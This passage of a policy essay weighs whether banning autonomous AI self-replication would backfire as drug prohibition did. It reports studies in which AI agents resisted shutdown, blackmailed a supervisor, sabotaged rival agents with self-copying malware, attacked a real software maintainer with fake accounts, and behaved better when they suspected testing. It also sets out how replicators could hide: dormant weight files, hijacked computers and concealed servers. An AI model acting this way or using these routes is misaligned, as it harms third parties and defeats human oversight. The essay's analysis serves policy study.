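These figures are weak evidence of a drive to survive. The operators had asked for uninterrupted service and had given the agent the controls, so starting another instance was arguably its job. The new instances also stayed within the same cluster. It is more worrying that several models went well beyond what the task seemed to need. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the rates are all multiples of 10 percent, which suggests only about ten runs for each.

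An earlier experiment by the same group is more directly relevant to penalties. Agents had to handle a changing workload, and Liu and colleagues report that threatening a model with shutdown could revive its attempts to replicate even when its instructions prohibited them. A law that threatened AI systems with deletion might therefore provoke some of the copying it was meant to prevent.

In other simulations, AI systems have resisted shutdown without copying themselves. Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* describes one in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its own shutdown. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports on a study at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which agents kept other bots from being deleted, although nobody had told them to.

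In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents wrote self-copying code that nobody had requested. Anthropic told three agents running the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each of several models, and each run lasted four hours.

The agents soon concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They locked rival accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their code as another agent's. Some of the malware replicated itself. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though some of those truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then backed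 down.

In this experiment, sabotage code copied itself, but the models did not. Still, the agents adopted a self-copying tool because it helped with an ordinary programming job, as instrumental convergence would predict. The experiment also partly supports Salib, because agents with identical weights fought each other when their assigned goals conflicted.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Deterrence also assumes that an offender who knows an act is forbidden will take this into account. Research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives reason to doubt this. In a July 2026 exercise, the institute had Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to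 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Even with 16 edits, it went ahead with the attack in every sample.

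Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

An explicit order not to attack worked much better than evidence of harm. When the researchers added one to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A 12 percent failure rate is still alarming, but the result suggests that a developer who wants a model to obey a replication ban should plainly prohibit copying in its instructions, and not rely on the model to understand why copying is dangerous. Asking a model is also a poor way to find out whether it would copy itself.

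Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four did so in 1 percent or fewer. Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated.

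The newest Claude models had low rates, but they also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their behavior was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 percent of samples. The newer models may be responding to p, the chance in the deterrence model that somebody is watching, rather than having lost a bad tendency through training. If so, they might behave worse when they believe nobody is watching.

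Practical obstacles stopped some models that showed little concern about harm. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason in their reasoning was its difficulty. In one case, a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, stopped Mythos 5 from creating an account. Such barriers can stop an offender that does not fear punishment, though more capable models may get past them more often.

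None of these experiments shows a model copying itself for its own sake. After the break-ins at its own exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incidents as serious as the four it had reported. It found no sign in those four that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, and by Anthropic's account none involved a model copying itself. For now, the more plausible danger is an agent that copies itself because the copies help with a task, and that disregards the harm. Training a model only to have no interest in its own survival would not address that danger.

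### An agent that pays its own way

A self-sovereign agent, one that pays for its own running, has another weakness that drug users do not share. It has to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and C is the total cost of running the agent over the same period. C includes inference (running the model), other software tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts.

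Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, a model whose developer says it costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. At that rate, an agent costs $24 a day to run. If it earned $30 a day (an invented figure) from small writing and programming jobs, it could save $6 a day toward setting up another copy.

Suppose that a ban makes computing harder for the agent to rent. Cloud companies demand proof of identity, so the agent has to go through middlemen, and its costs rise by half to $36 a day. It now loses $6 a day, and with savings of $180 it can run for 30 days before it stops. Freezing some of its income would have a similar effect. If authorities intercepted one payment in five, its expected revenue would fall to $24 a day, which would cover its original costs but leave nothing to pay for a copy.

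A dependent drug user responds differently to a price rise. Suppose he spends $24 a day on heroin and his price elasticity of demand is −0.5. If the price goes up by half, he buys about 18 percent less, but his spending rises to roughly $29 a day. He may borrow or steal the extra money, and the dealer takes in more than before.

Every heroin dealer bears the costs of prohibition, so the market price rises to cover them. The agent cannot pass on its costs this way, because others sell the same service legally. An agent that writes product descriptions competes with people and lawful AI services that don't have to pay to evade a replication ban, so its customers leave if it raises its prices. For this agent, a ban works like a tax on one firm in a competitive industry, which puts the firm out of business if the tax is large enough.

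It is unclear whether many agents can break even. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day, before costs. They also cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects in which leading agents completed only 2.5 percent to a professional standard. Agents have improved much since then, so that figure probably understates what they could earn today.

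Copies may also drive down their own income. In Anthropic's experiments, agents running the same model tended to make the same choices. When the company asked each agent in one group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. If hundreds of copies offered the same service, its price would fall, and some would fail even without a ban.

On the other hand, running costs are falling. If the agent in the example cost $6 a day to run, a ban would have to raise its costs fivefold to use up the same $30 of revenue. That revenue might also fall, because lawful competitors would have cheaper computing too. But an agent could keep operating under considerable enforcement if it found a well-paid niche or had a human backer willing to cover its losses.

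### When someone else pays for the computing

The break-even argument fails if the agent steals its computing power. Servers and inference make up most of the $24 a day in the example, and on a hijacked machine the owner pays for them. If the agent's own costs fall to $1 a day, it only has to earn $1 a day to keep running. If they fall to nothing, it needs no income, and rules that raise the price of renting servers don't affect it.

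Such rules could make theft more attractive relative to renting. Before the ban, an agent that rents has a surplus of $6 a day and can stay out of trouble. After the ban it loses money, while an agent on stolen hardware carries on as before. An agent capable of both might switch. Anthropic reports that during the incident with the Python package, Mythos 5 tried to get an email address but could not register one without a phone number. It tried to buy a number with payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency, without success, and then turned to a free email service that the software library had not blocked. It was not trying to copy itself, but it looked for another route when it could not pay.

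Crime can also solve the problem by raising revenue. Lawful competitors hold down the price of product descriptions, but they do not compete in fraud or extortion. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady income may find illegal work pays better, even if its developer never intended this. A ban that shut replicators out of lawful work would leave crime as the main source of income for those that continued.

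### How this changes the backfire argument

The critics' claim that demand survives a ban is weaker when the offender is an AI. Heroin users still want heroin after it becomes illegal, but a developer who faces heavy penalties can try to train the next model not to copy itself, and that training does not have to overcome a biological craving. Some people may still want AIs that copy themselves, but an AI's own tendency to do so is not fixed.

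The claim that a ban drives supply underground is also weaker for AI agents, at least for those that rent their computers and do lawful work. Many of them would stop operating because they could not charge enough to cover the cost of hiding.

The claim that the hidden version is worse is stronger when the offender is the AI itself. Liability works best on responsible developers, and higher costs do the most harm to agents that pay their bills, so the remaining replicators would be more likely to run on stolen machines or fund themselves through crime. Threats of punishment would have little effect on them.

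The loss of public oversight could also be more serious than with drugs. A developer who might go to prison over an escaped model has a reason to keep quiet about it, and the model's account may mislead investigators. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behavior reliably. A ban could reduce the incentive to keep quiet by giving lighter penalties to developers who promptly report an escape.

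## Whether people want AI that copies itself

A developer may be able to train a model not to copy itself, but after a ban people could still want self-copying AI and pay for it or build it themselves. People want several things from AI, and only some of them involve copying.

Nearly everyone who uses AI wants what it produces, such as code, pictures or answers. A smaller group wants an agent that no platform can switch off, because a platform might close the agent's account or change its rules. Some people want a self-copying AI for its own sake. They may be curious about what it would do, believe it ought to exist, or hope it will cause damage.

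If a replication ban left ordinary AI services legal, people who want AI's output could keep buying it from lawful companies. An underground market would then serve only people who want unstoppable agents or who want replicators for their own sake.

### What would stay on sale

A heroin ban removes the whole product, and methadone only partly replaces it for users who obey the law. A ban on AI replication would remove one feature, which most customers never asked for. Someone who pays for help with a tax return has no use for a model that can set up a copy of itself on a server in another country, and might pay extra for one that can't.

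Removing a feature from a product can leave buyers dissatisfied. During US alcohol Prohibition, brewers could still sell "near beer" with less than half a percent of alcohol, but many drinkers went to bootleggers because they wanted the alcohol.

The ban on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, resembles a replication ban more than drug prohibition does. Few refrigerator buyers cared which gas was inside, and manufacturers moved to substitutes when rich countries stopped making CFCs in the mid-1990s. Smugglers still supplied Americans whose old car air conditioners needed the banned gas, but that market shrank as the cars wore out. In the 2010s, factories in eastern China secretly used a banned CFC to make insulating foam, apparently because it was cheaper. Emissions fell again after scientists reported them in 2018.

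The people who bought that foam had not asked for CFCs. Something similar could happen with AI if a service running on hijacked computers charged less than lawful services and its customers didn't ask why. Otherwise, an illegal seller has little to offer someone who only wants the output.

Canada's legalization of recreational cannabis in October 2018 gives some idea of how many customers legal sellers can win from illegal ones. At the end of 2019, a legal gram still cost almost twice as much as an illegal one, according to users' reports to Statistics Canada. In Health Canada's survey that year, a little over a third of users said they usually got their cannabis from a legal source. By 2024, after thousands of licensed shops had opened and legal prices had fallen, about seven in ten did. The others included people who grew their own or got it from friends, as well as customers of illegal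 sellers.

These are shares of users, and heavy users buy far more than occasional ones, so illegal sellers may have kept a different share of the money. Legal shops also took about five years to get this far, because they had to win customers from established dealers. Under a replication ban, lawful AI companies would start with almost the whole market, and a self-copying competitor would have to win customers from them.

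Some customers want output that lawful services refuse to give, such as help with fraud. They don't need a replicator for this either, because they can download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and run it on their own computer.

### Why someone would launch a self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues consider why a developer would release an agent that pays for itself and can escape its developer's control. One motive is profit. A platform can suspend an agent's account, limit its use of a service or change its policies, so an agent that depends less on any one platform should earn more reliably over time. The risk for the developer is that an agent nobody can switch off may start losing money or breaking the law.

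Other developers might release an agent as an open-ended experiment. Qu and colleagues compare this to the early days of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free-software project, none of which began as a way to make money. They also list ideology and malice as motives.

Qu and colleagues may underestimate how well the law would deter the experimenters. Bitcoin's inventor worked under a false name, but the founders of the Web and GNU used their real names and wanted others to join them. People who work that openly have careers to lose, so a ban would probably stop many of them.

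Better evidence on motives comes from people who have built such agents. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) spent 60 to 90 minutes interviewing each of 13 people who had deployed "decentralized" agents, which hold the keys to their own money and are meant to run beyond any single company's control. They also analyzed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 conference on AI agents and Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The sample is small, and they found participants by writing to known developers and asking for referrals, so the study cannot show how common such people are.

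Participants' main motive was that they trusted machines more than people. One developer told Hu and colleagues that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". In cryptocurrency markets, investors worry that a project's founder will sell all his coins and disappear. He can't sell them if only the agent has the key to them. Many of these agents run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Other participants disliked the concentration of power in large companies.

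None of this requires an agent to copy itself. An agent that distributes a charity's grants could give donors the protection they wanted by running on a single sealed chip and publishing every payment. Someone who wants an agent to survive the loss of its server needs a second copy, but could arrange one in advance with another hosting company. A human would have approved that copy, so it would not be autonomous replication. A ban would mostly frustrate people who want an agent to be beyond everyone's control, including their own.

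Even the agents that exist fall short of that. One participant pointed out that their AI models and most of their interactions are on centralized systems. Another said that most agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data or their access to outside services. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly notes that an agent with its own digital wallet can pay without asking anyone, but whoever administers the agent's server can still shut it down.

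### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

The most famous agent with money of its own is Truth Terminal. Andy Ayrey trained it from an open-weight Llama model using conversations with a modified version of Claude, and let it post on the social network X with limited autonomy, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. It asked for funding in its posts, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin.

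Fans then launched a meme coin called $GOAT in response to Truth Terminal's posts. A meme coin is a cryptocurrency that people buy as a joke or in the hope that the price will rise. Hu and colleagues report that the coin's valuation peaked at $1 billion in December 2024, and that Truth Terminal came to control tokens worth millions.

People were involved in Truth Terminal at every stage. A wealthy donor provided the first money, fans made the coin, and speculators pushed up its price. Ayrey also considered a charitable trust, whose board of trustees would hold the agent's assets and guide its development. The agent did not copy itself, so a replication ban would not have applied to it.

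Spore.fun came closer to what a ban would forbid. Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched it in December 2024 as a contest among AI agents to survive and reproduce. Each agent issued a meme coin, advertised it on X, and was supposed to pay for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings, such as how often they posted. An agent that missed the target within a set period, for example 14 days, was meant to destroy itself.

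*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the project through about 17,000 posts, public transaction records and two interviews with its developers. The reproduction rule worked as designed. The original agent had two children, followed by generations of six, four and one. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants were dead. The original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet and a coin worth $1.1 million in total.

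Under Spore.fun's rules, only AI could create AI, but the agents needed a lot of human help. Automated traders ruined the launches of new coins by buying them up the moment they went on sale, leaving little for anyone else. The developers had to rewrite the launch procedure twice to save later generations. Pranksters repeated an insult to an agent until it began using it too. X limited how much the agents could post and could have suspended them at any time, and the developers kept a kill switch.

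Nearly all the money came from speculators rather than people paying for a service the agents performed, and the self-copying may have been part of the attraction. One person interviewed by Hu and colleagues compared the coins to game tokens that buyers don't mind losing. A ban would probably reduce this kind of demand sharply, because if exchanges refused to list the coins of self-copying agents, speculators could choose from thousands of other meme coins, whereas a heroin user has few alternatives.

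The sums are also small for an illegal market. The research organization RAND estimated that Americans spent nearly $150 billion on cannabis, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine in 2016. A coin's total value doesn't show how much income it brings in, because it is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence, and the price would collapse if all the holders tried to sell. But a replicator doesn't need much money. At the last section's example running cost of $24 a day, $114,072 would keep one agent running for 13 years.

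### Launches in 2026

Developers have kept releasing agents of this type. The entrepreneur Sigil Wen created Automaton, an open-source agent that pays its bills in cryptocurrency. In the project's notes, he defines an automaton as a "self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" that needs no human operator, and gives the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." In February he said that thousands were already running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026).

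That figure is Wen's own, and it doesn't show how many of the agents had copied themselves or covered their costs. By the same account, agents were using up $1,000 of server credits within minutes as they competed to earn money from prediction markets and online software. An agent that runs on credits still depends on a sponsor. Wen also argues that building autonomous AI in the open is safer than building it in private, which is close to what critics of a ban believe.

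*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes research into whether a network of software agents can survive and grow without further human help after a person starts it with a single server. The agents deliver files to users and rent more servers. The researchers ran the actual software on realistic replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full-scale live release. Their motive appears to be scientific curiosity, and they could still learn most of what they want to know if a ban allowed contained experiments.

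Other agents have to earn money but are not known to copy themselves. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reports receiving an email from an agent that said it had a server, a digital wallet with $4.75 in it and 24 hours to reach $10. He adds that its operator had forbidden it to use the operator's identity, get around identity checks or claim to be human.

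Journalists at Futurism received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on the iLands platform, most of them asking for paid work. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an agent called Yun that had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20. Its advertisement had attracted no orders in 26 days. Yun's profile picture showed what looked like a child, and its email described looking for work as a matter of survival.

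Yun's lack of orders is only one example, but it fits the expectation that customers have little reason to choose a self-funding agent over an ordinary AI service. Yun also appealed to sympathy, which did not move Futurism's staff. People who give money to keep an agent running are paying for its existence rather than its work.

A broader survey of agents that use blockchains, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), found that most projects involved agents that assist people. Agents that pay for their own operation were in one of the parts of its classification with the fewest projects. This could mean that few people want them or that they are hard to build. The survey treats the gap as an opportunity for developers. If the gap is mostly technical, better models may fill it.

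### Criminals who want a tool

Criminals already use software that spreads by itself to assemble botnets, networks of hijacked computers that they can rent out or use to overwhelm websites. An AI version could look for new weaknesses as it spread. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals speeding up familiar attacks with AI agents than about AI spreading on its own initiative. The models in the experiment they were discussing had copied themselves because researchers told them to.

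But a criminal who wants money may not want an AI that copies itself, because he can run an agent on his own server and have it break into other machines without moving the model. Live Science also quotes experts who say that copying a large model means moving a lot of data, which would look suspicious on a monitored network.

Uncontrolled spread can also be a poor way to make money. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked people's files and demanded payment, hit more than 200,000 computers in 2017 but brought in only about $140,000. Ransomware gangs, many of which choose their victims and negotiate with them, collected more than $1 billion in 2023, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. WannaCry had faults that a better design might have avoided, but it also drew the attention of governments worldwide within hours.

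Criminal demand is therefore real, but criminals mostly want access to other people's computers, and self-copying is one of several ways to get it. A replication ban would not push this activity underground, because breaking into computers is already a crime and the people who do it already hide. For the same reason, the ban would add little deterrence. It might still help police if it led developers and hosts to report copies sooner.

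The lack of control that makes a replicator awkward for an extortionist might not bother a state or saboteur who cares more about disrupting a rival's hospitals or banks than about money. Lawful AI services do nothing to reduce this demand, because it doesn't come from customers.

### People who are attached to a model

Some users want a particular AI to keep existing. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a friend or a creative partner, and within days the company restored paying users' access to the old model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it on a given day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

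Most of these campaigners wanted to keep talking to GPT-4o, not to free it from human control. A company can meet that demand legally by keeping an old model available or releasing its weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this does not oblige the company to let anyone use them.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 LessWrong post by Adele Lopez, collected cases, many from Reddit, in which a chatbot took on a mystical persona during long conversations and its user came to believe it had awakened. Some of these users then posted prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chats, wrote texts meant to preserve it, and campaigned for AI rights. GPT-4o was the model most often involved.

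These personas spread as text that people pasted into services companies were already running. The model's weights didn't move, and OpenAI could have shut the model down at any time. Lopez also went looking for her cases, so they don't show how common the behavior is, and it is hard to tell how much the personas led their users rather than the reverse.

Still, her examples show that some people will do unpaid work to keep an AI character alive and help it reach others. With an open-weight model, a devoted user could supply a server, pay the bills and ignore a takedown order. Prohibition might even add to the appeal, because supporters would want to rescue an AI threatened with deletion. Drug users, by contrast, don't usually care what happens to a particular supply as long as they can get more.

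### A few committed people

Because people could still buy lawful AI, a ban on self-copying AI would probably create far less illegal revenue than the cocaine trade. Hobbyists spending their savings, or users keeping a favorite persona on a rented server, have no territory to fight over and little money for bribes. The critics' prediction of a rich and violent black market is therefore weak for self-copying AI.

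The main exception is a replicator that earns money from another illegal trade. Qu and colleagues mention a platform where AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks, and imagine an agent hiring contractors to distribute drugs. That could lead to violence, but the customers would be paying for drugs rather than for AI that copies itself.

Low demand gives less assurance that there will be few replicators. A drug dealer has to keep finding customers, but someone who releases a replicator has to succeed only once. If the copies can earn enough to pay for their computing, or steal it, they need nothing more from the person who released them. Qu and colleagues similarly warn against dismissing self-sovereign agents because they are rare. Early malware and botnets were also rare, but had lasting effects.

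The people most likely to obey a ban also run the experiments that are easiest to watch. Spore.fun's developers gave interviews and kept a kill switch, and Wen publishes his code. If they stopped, outsiders would learn less about how these agents fail, and a larger share of the remaining releases would come from people who want to do harm. A ban that allowed contained experiments under license would lose less of this information.

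How much a ban could achieve by deterring most people depends on each replicator's chance of survival. If there are n separate releases and each has a chance s of establishing itself, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − s)^n

Suppose 100 people would release a replicator if it were legal. Five of them are skilled and determined, and each has a 20 percent chance of success. The other 95 are hobbyists with a 1 percent chance each. The chance that at least one replicator survives is about 87 percent. If a ban deters all the hobbyists but none of the skilled five, the chance falls only to 67 percent, even though the ban has stopped 95 percent of releases.

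The numbers are invented, but they show how a ban could do well by the standards of drug enforcement and still leave most of the danger. The ban would make a surviving replicator more likely if it led the five to hide their replicators better, and this raised each one's chance of success from 20 percent to more than about 34 percent.

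## The hardware and electricity a large model needs

The computer a replicator needs partly determines how well a few determined people could hide it. The largest models normally need a server that weighs about 130 kilograms and draws as much power as a row of houses. This gives enforcers some advantages over large copies that they lack with drugs, but the electricity use is one of the weaker advantages.

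### One running copy

A model runs at full speed only when its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips that do the calculating. Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and they can store each parameter in more or fewer bits. Since a byte is eight bits, the memory needed in bytes is

parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up one trillion bytes, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Anyone can download Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025.

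Nvidia's H200, a chip designed for AI data centers, has 141 GB of memory, according to Lenovo Press. Nvidia's DGX H200 server holds eight of these chips, and Nvidia lists its total chip memory as 1,128 GB and its maximum power draw as about 10.2 kilowatts. The trillion-parameter model would fit in that memory, with 128 GB left for the text it is working on. The version of this server with older H100 chips is 90 centimeters deep and weighs up to 130 kilograms, according to Nvidia's manual.

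Storing each parameter in fewer bits proportionally reduces the hardware needed. These are rough calculations from the figures above, with power estimated in proportion to the number of chips.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 15 | 19 kW |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 8 | 10 kW |
| 4 | 500 GB | 4 | 5 kW |

Using fewer bits per weight usually reduces accuracy, but the loss can be small. Moonshot released a later version of Kimi K2 in a 4-bit format.

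An operator who can tolerate slow output needs much less hardware and electricity. In January 2025 the engineer Matthew Carrigan published a parts list for a $6,000 computer that ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, at 8-bit precision. The computer had no AI chips and kept the weights in 768 GB of ordinary memory. It drew less than 400 watts, but it produced only six to eight tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, an agent would need most of an hour to write what a data center could produce in a minute or two. Some criminals and hobbyists could tolerate that delay.

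Speed matters more to a self-sovereign agent because it has to earn enough to cover its own costs. The $24 a day in the earlier example is roughly what a customer pays for one stream of output from hardware shared with many others. An agent that runs its own copy has to pay for the whole server. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, eight chips cost $576 a day. One loaded copy can work on many jobs at once, so the agent could still break even, but it would need 20 jobs that each paid $30 a day.

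### What cannabis growers did with ten kilowatts

An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so the server uses as much electricity as eight homes. People have hidden that much electricity use in basements for decades, since ten of the 1,000-watt lamps common in indoor cannabis growing use the same amount.

American police looked for marijuana growers by asking power companies for customers' records and by pointing heat-sensing cameras at houses. In 1992 federal agents scanned Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon from a car across the street and saw that his garage roof was unusually warm. They used the scan, informants' tips and his electricity bills to get a search warrant, and found more than 100 plants. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the scan was itself a search, and so required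 a warrant, because it revealed details of the home that the agents could not otherwise have learned without going in.

The ruling protects homes, so it offers little help to someone who runs a server in a rented warehouse. Police could also still get electricity bills, and in 2011 a federal appeals court rejected a grower's argument that the ruling should have prevented this. In 2004, Canada's Supreme Court allowed police to scan for heat from aircraft without a warrant.

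British Columbia went further in 2006 and let towns obtain the addresses of homes that used more than 93 kilowatt-hours a day. A server running at 10.2 kilowatts uses 245 a day, so a town could have found it this way. Inspectors also visited homes where nobody was growing cannabis. Many growers avoided the list by wiring around their meters, which can start fires. By about 2010 the province's main power company estimated that thieves, many of them growers, were taking 850 gigawatt-hours a year, enough to run about 9,500 of these servers.

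Most cannabis growers seem to have avoided arrest. The criminologist Martin Bouchard estimated in 2007 that Quebec police caught only a few percent of the province's growers in a year, based on how often they arrested the same people twice. Not all of those growers used lamps, but indoor growing was a large industry by then. In 2012 the energy researcher Evan Mills estimated that it used about 1 percent of American electricity, though some of the growing was legal under state medical laws.

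Smart meters may make a home server easier to spot because it draws power day and night, while an electric car might draw ten kilowatts for only a few hours. In a data center, electricity use is almost no help in detecting a forbidden copy. A large AI data center can draw 100 megawatts, and one server accounts for about a ten-thousandth of that. A forbidden copy also uses power in much the same way as a lawful model.

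### Few chipmakers, few large landlords

AI chips are much harder to produce than cannabis or opium. Afghan farmers often grow poppy on less than a hectare, and any farmer with seed can start. Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. A drug dealer who loses one supplier can look for another farmer, but no small producer could replace TSMC.

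This concentration is less useful against a replicator than it sounds, because a replicator could use existing chips even if production stopped tomorrow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could together do as much computing as about 22 million H100s. A thousand copies of the trillion-parameter model, at eight chips each, would need well under a tenth of 1 percent of that capacity.

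The companies that rent out chips are a better place to look. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together account for more than half of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. A cloud company knows which account is paying for each machine and can refuse customers who won't prove their identity. Even an ordinary phone-number check at first stopped Mythos 5 from opening an email account.

The United States already requires some checks of this kind, though not to prevent replication. In January 2026 it began to consider individual applications to export H200s to China, and the conditions include knowing the customer and controlling remote access, according to Baker McKenzie. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must list intended remote users in countries such as China, Iran and North Korea, and check that there are limits on transferring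 model weights. A replication ban could extend the same duties to others who rent out computing hardware.

An identity check would still miss many cases. A customer's name doesn't show which model the customer is running, and an agent might copy itself through the account of a respectable company that was using it. Criminals also buy stolen identities, and there are hundreds of smaller cloud companies, some in countries that might never join a ban. But police start with more information about rented chips than about street drugs, because drug buyers don't open accounts or get monthly bills.

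### A copy that is not running

All of these checks depend on the copy using hardware. When nobody is running it, a copy is only a file. The weights of the trillion-parameter model fit on a portable drive the size of a phone, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in a little over two hours. The drive can then sit in a drawer for years without electricity.

Drugs can also be stored, but a stockpile like the Afghan traffickers' shrinks with every sale. A file can start any number of running copies without being used up, so a single surviving file could replace all the copies that had been shut down. A takedown (finding and disabling a running copy) doesn't affect stored files, and police would have no good way to count them.

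A dormant copy runs only if a person, or a program already running elsewhere, starts it. That program could be tiny and wait for months on a cheap server before renting the hardware for the full model. Cloud companies would have a chance to stop it at that point, if they were still checking.

A ban on possessing the file, like the one the Sanders bill proposes for models with its listed traits, would in principle cover dormant copies. To enforce it, police would have to search private disks, and most people who had downloaded a popular open-weight model would have done so for ordinary reasons. American export law, by contrast, has loosened its controls on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US rule of November 19, 2026 removed a January 2025 export classification for model weights. The government had announced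 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework containing that classification.

### The black market in AI chips

The trade in restricted chips is the closest existing thing to a black market in AI hardware. The United States has barred unlicensed sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the limits a year later. Chinese companies still want the chips badly, and reselling them inside China is not illegal. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) reported 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

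Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that court documents and journalists reported as smuggled, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese resellers by the volume each one handled. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the first method assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based that share partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and acknowledges that it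 could be as low as 10 percent or as high as 80 percent.

Two cases make up about 90 percent of the known volume in Epoch AI's list. One is an indictment involving the server maker Super Micro. The other is a set of press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appears to have imported many more chips than its data centers contain. This pattern looks more like corporate fraud than like thousands of couriers carrying cocaine, though small smugglers may be harder to catch.

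The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the Super Micro indictment, which concerns $2.5 billion worth of servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the company was a front, and that a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent many of them to China. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. Security cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

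One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that a third man is still at large. It counts 14 defendants across five American prosecutions. In one of the other cases, prosecutors say a fake real-estate company in Tampa helped send 400 older Nvidia chips to China (Fortune, 2026). Police stopped two further shipments.

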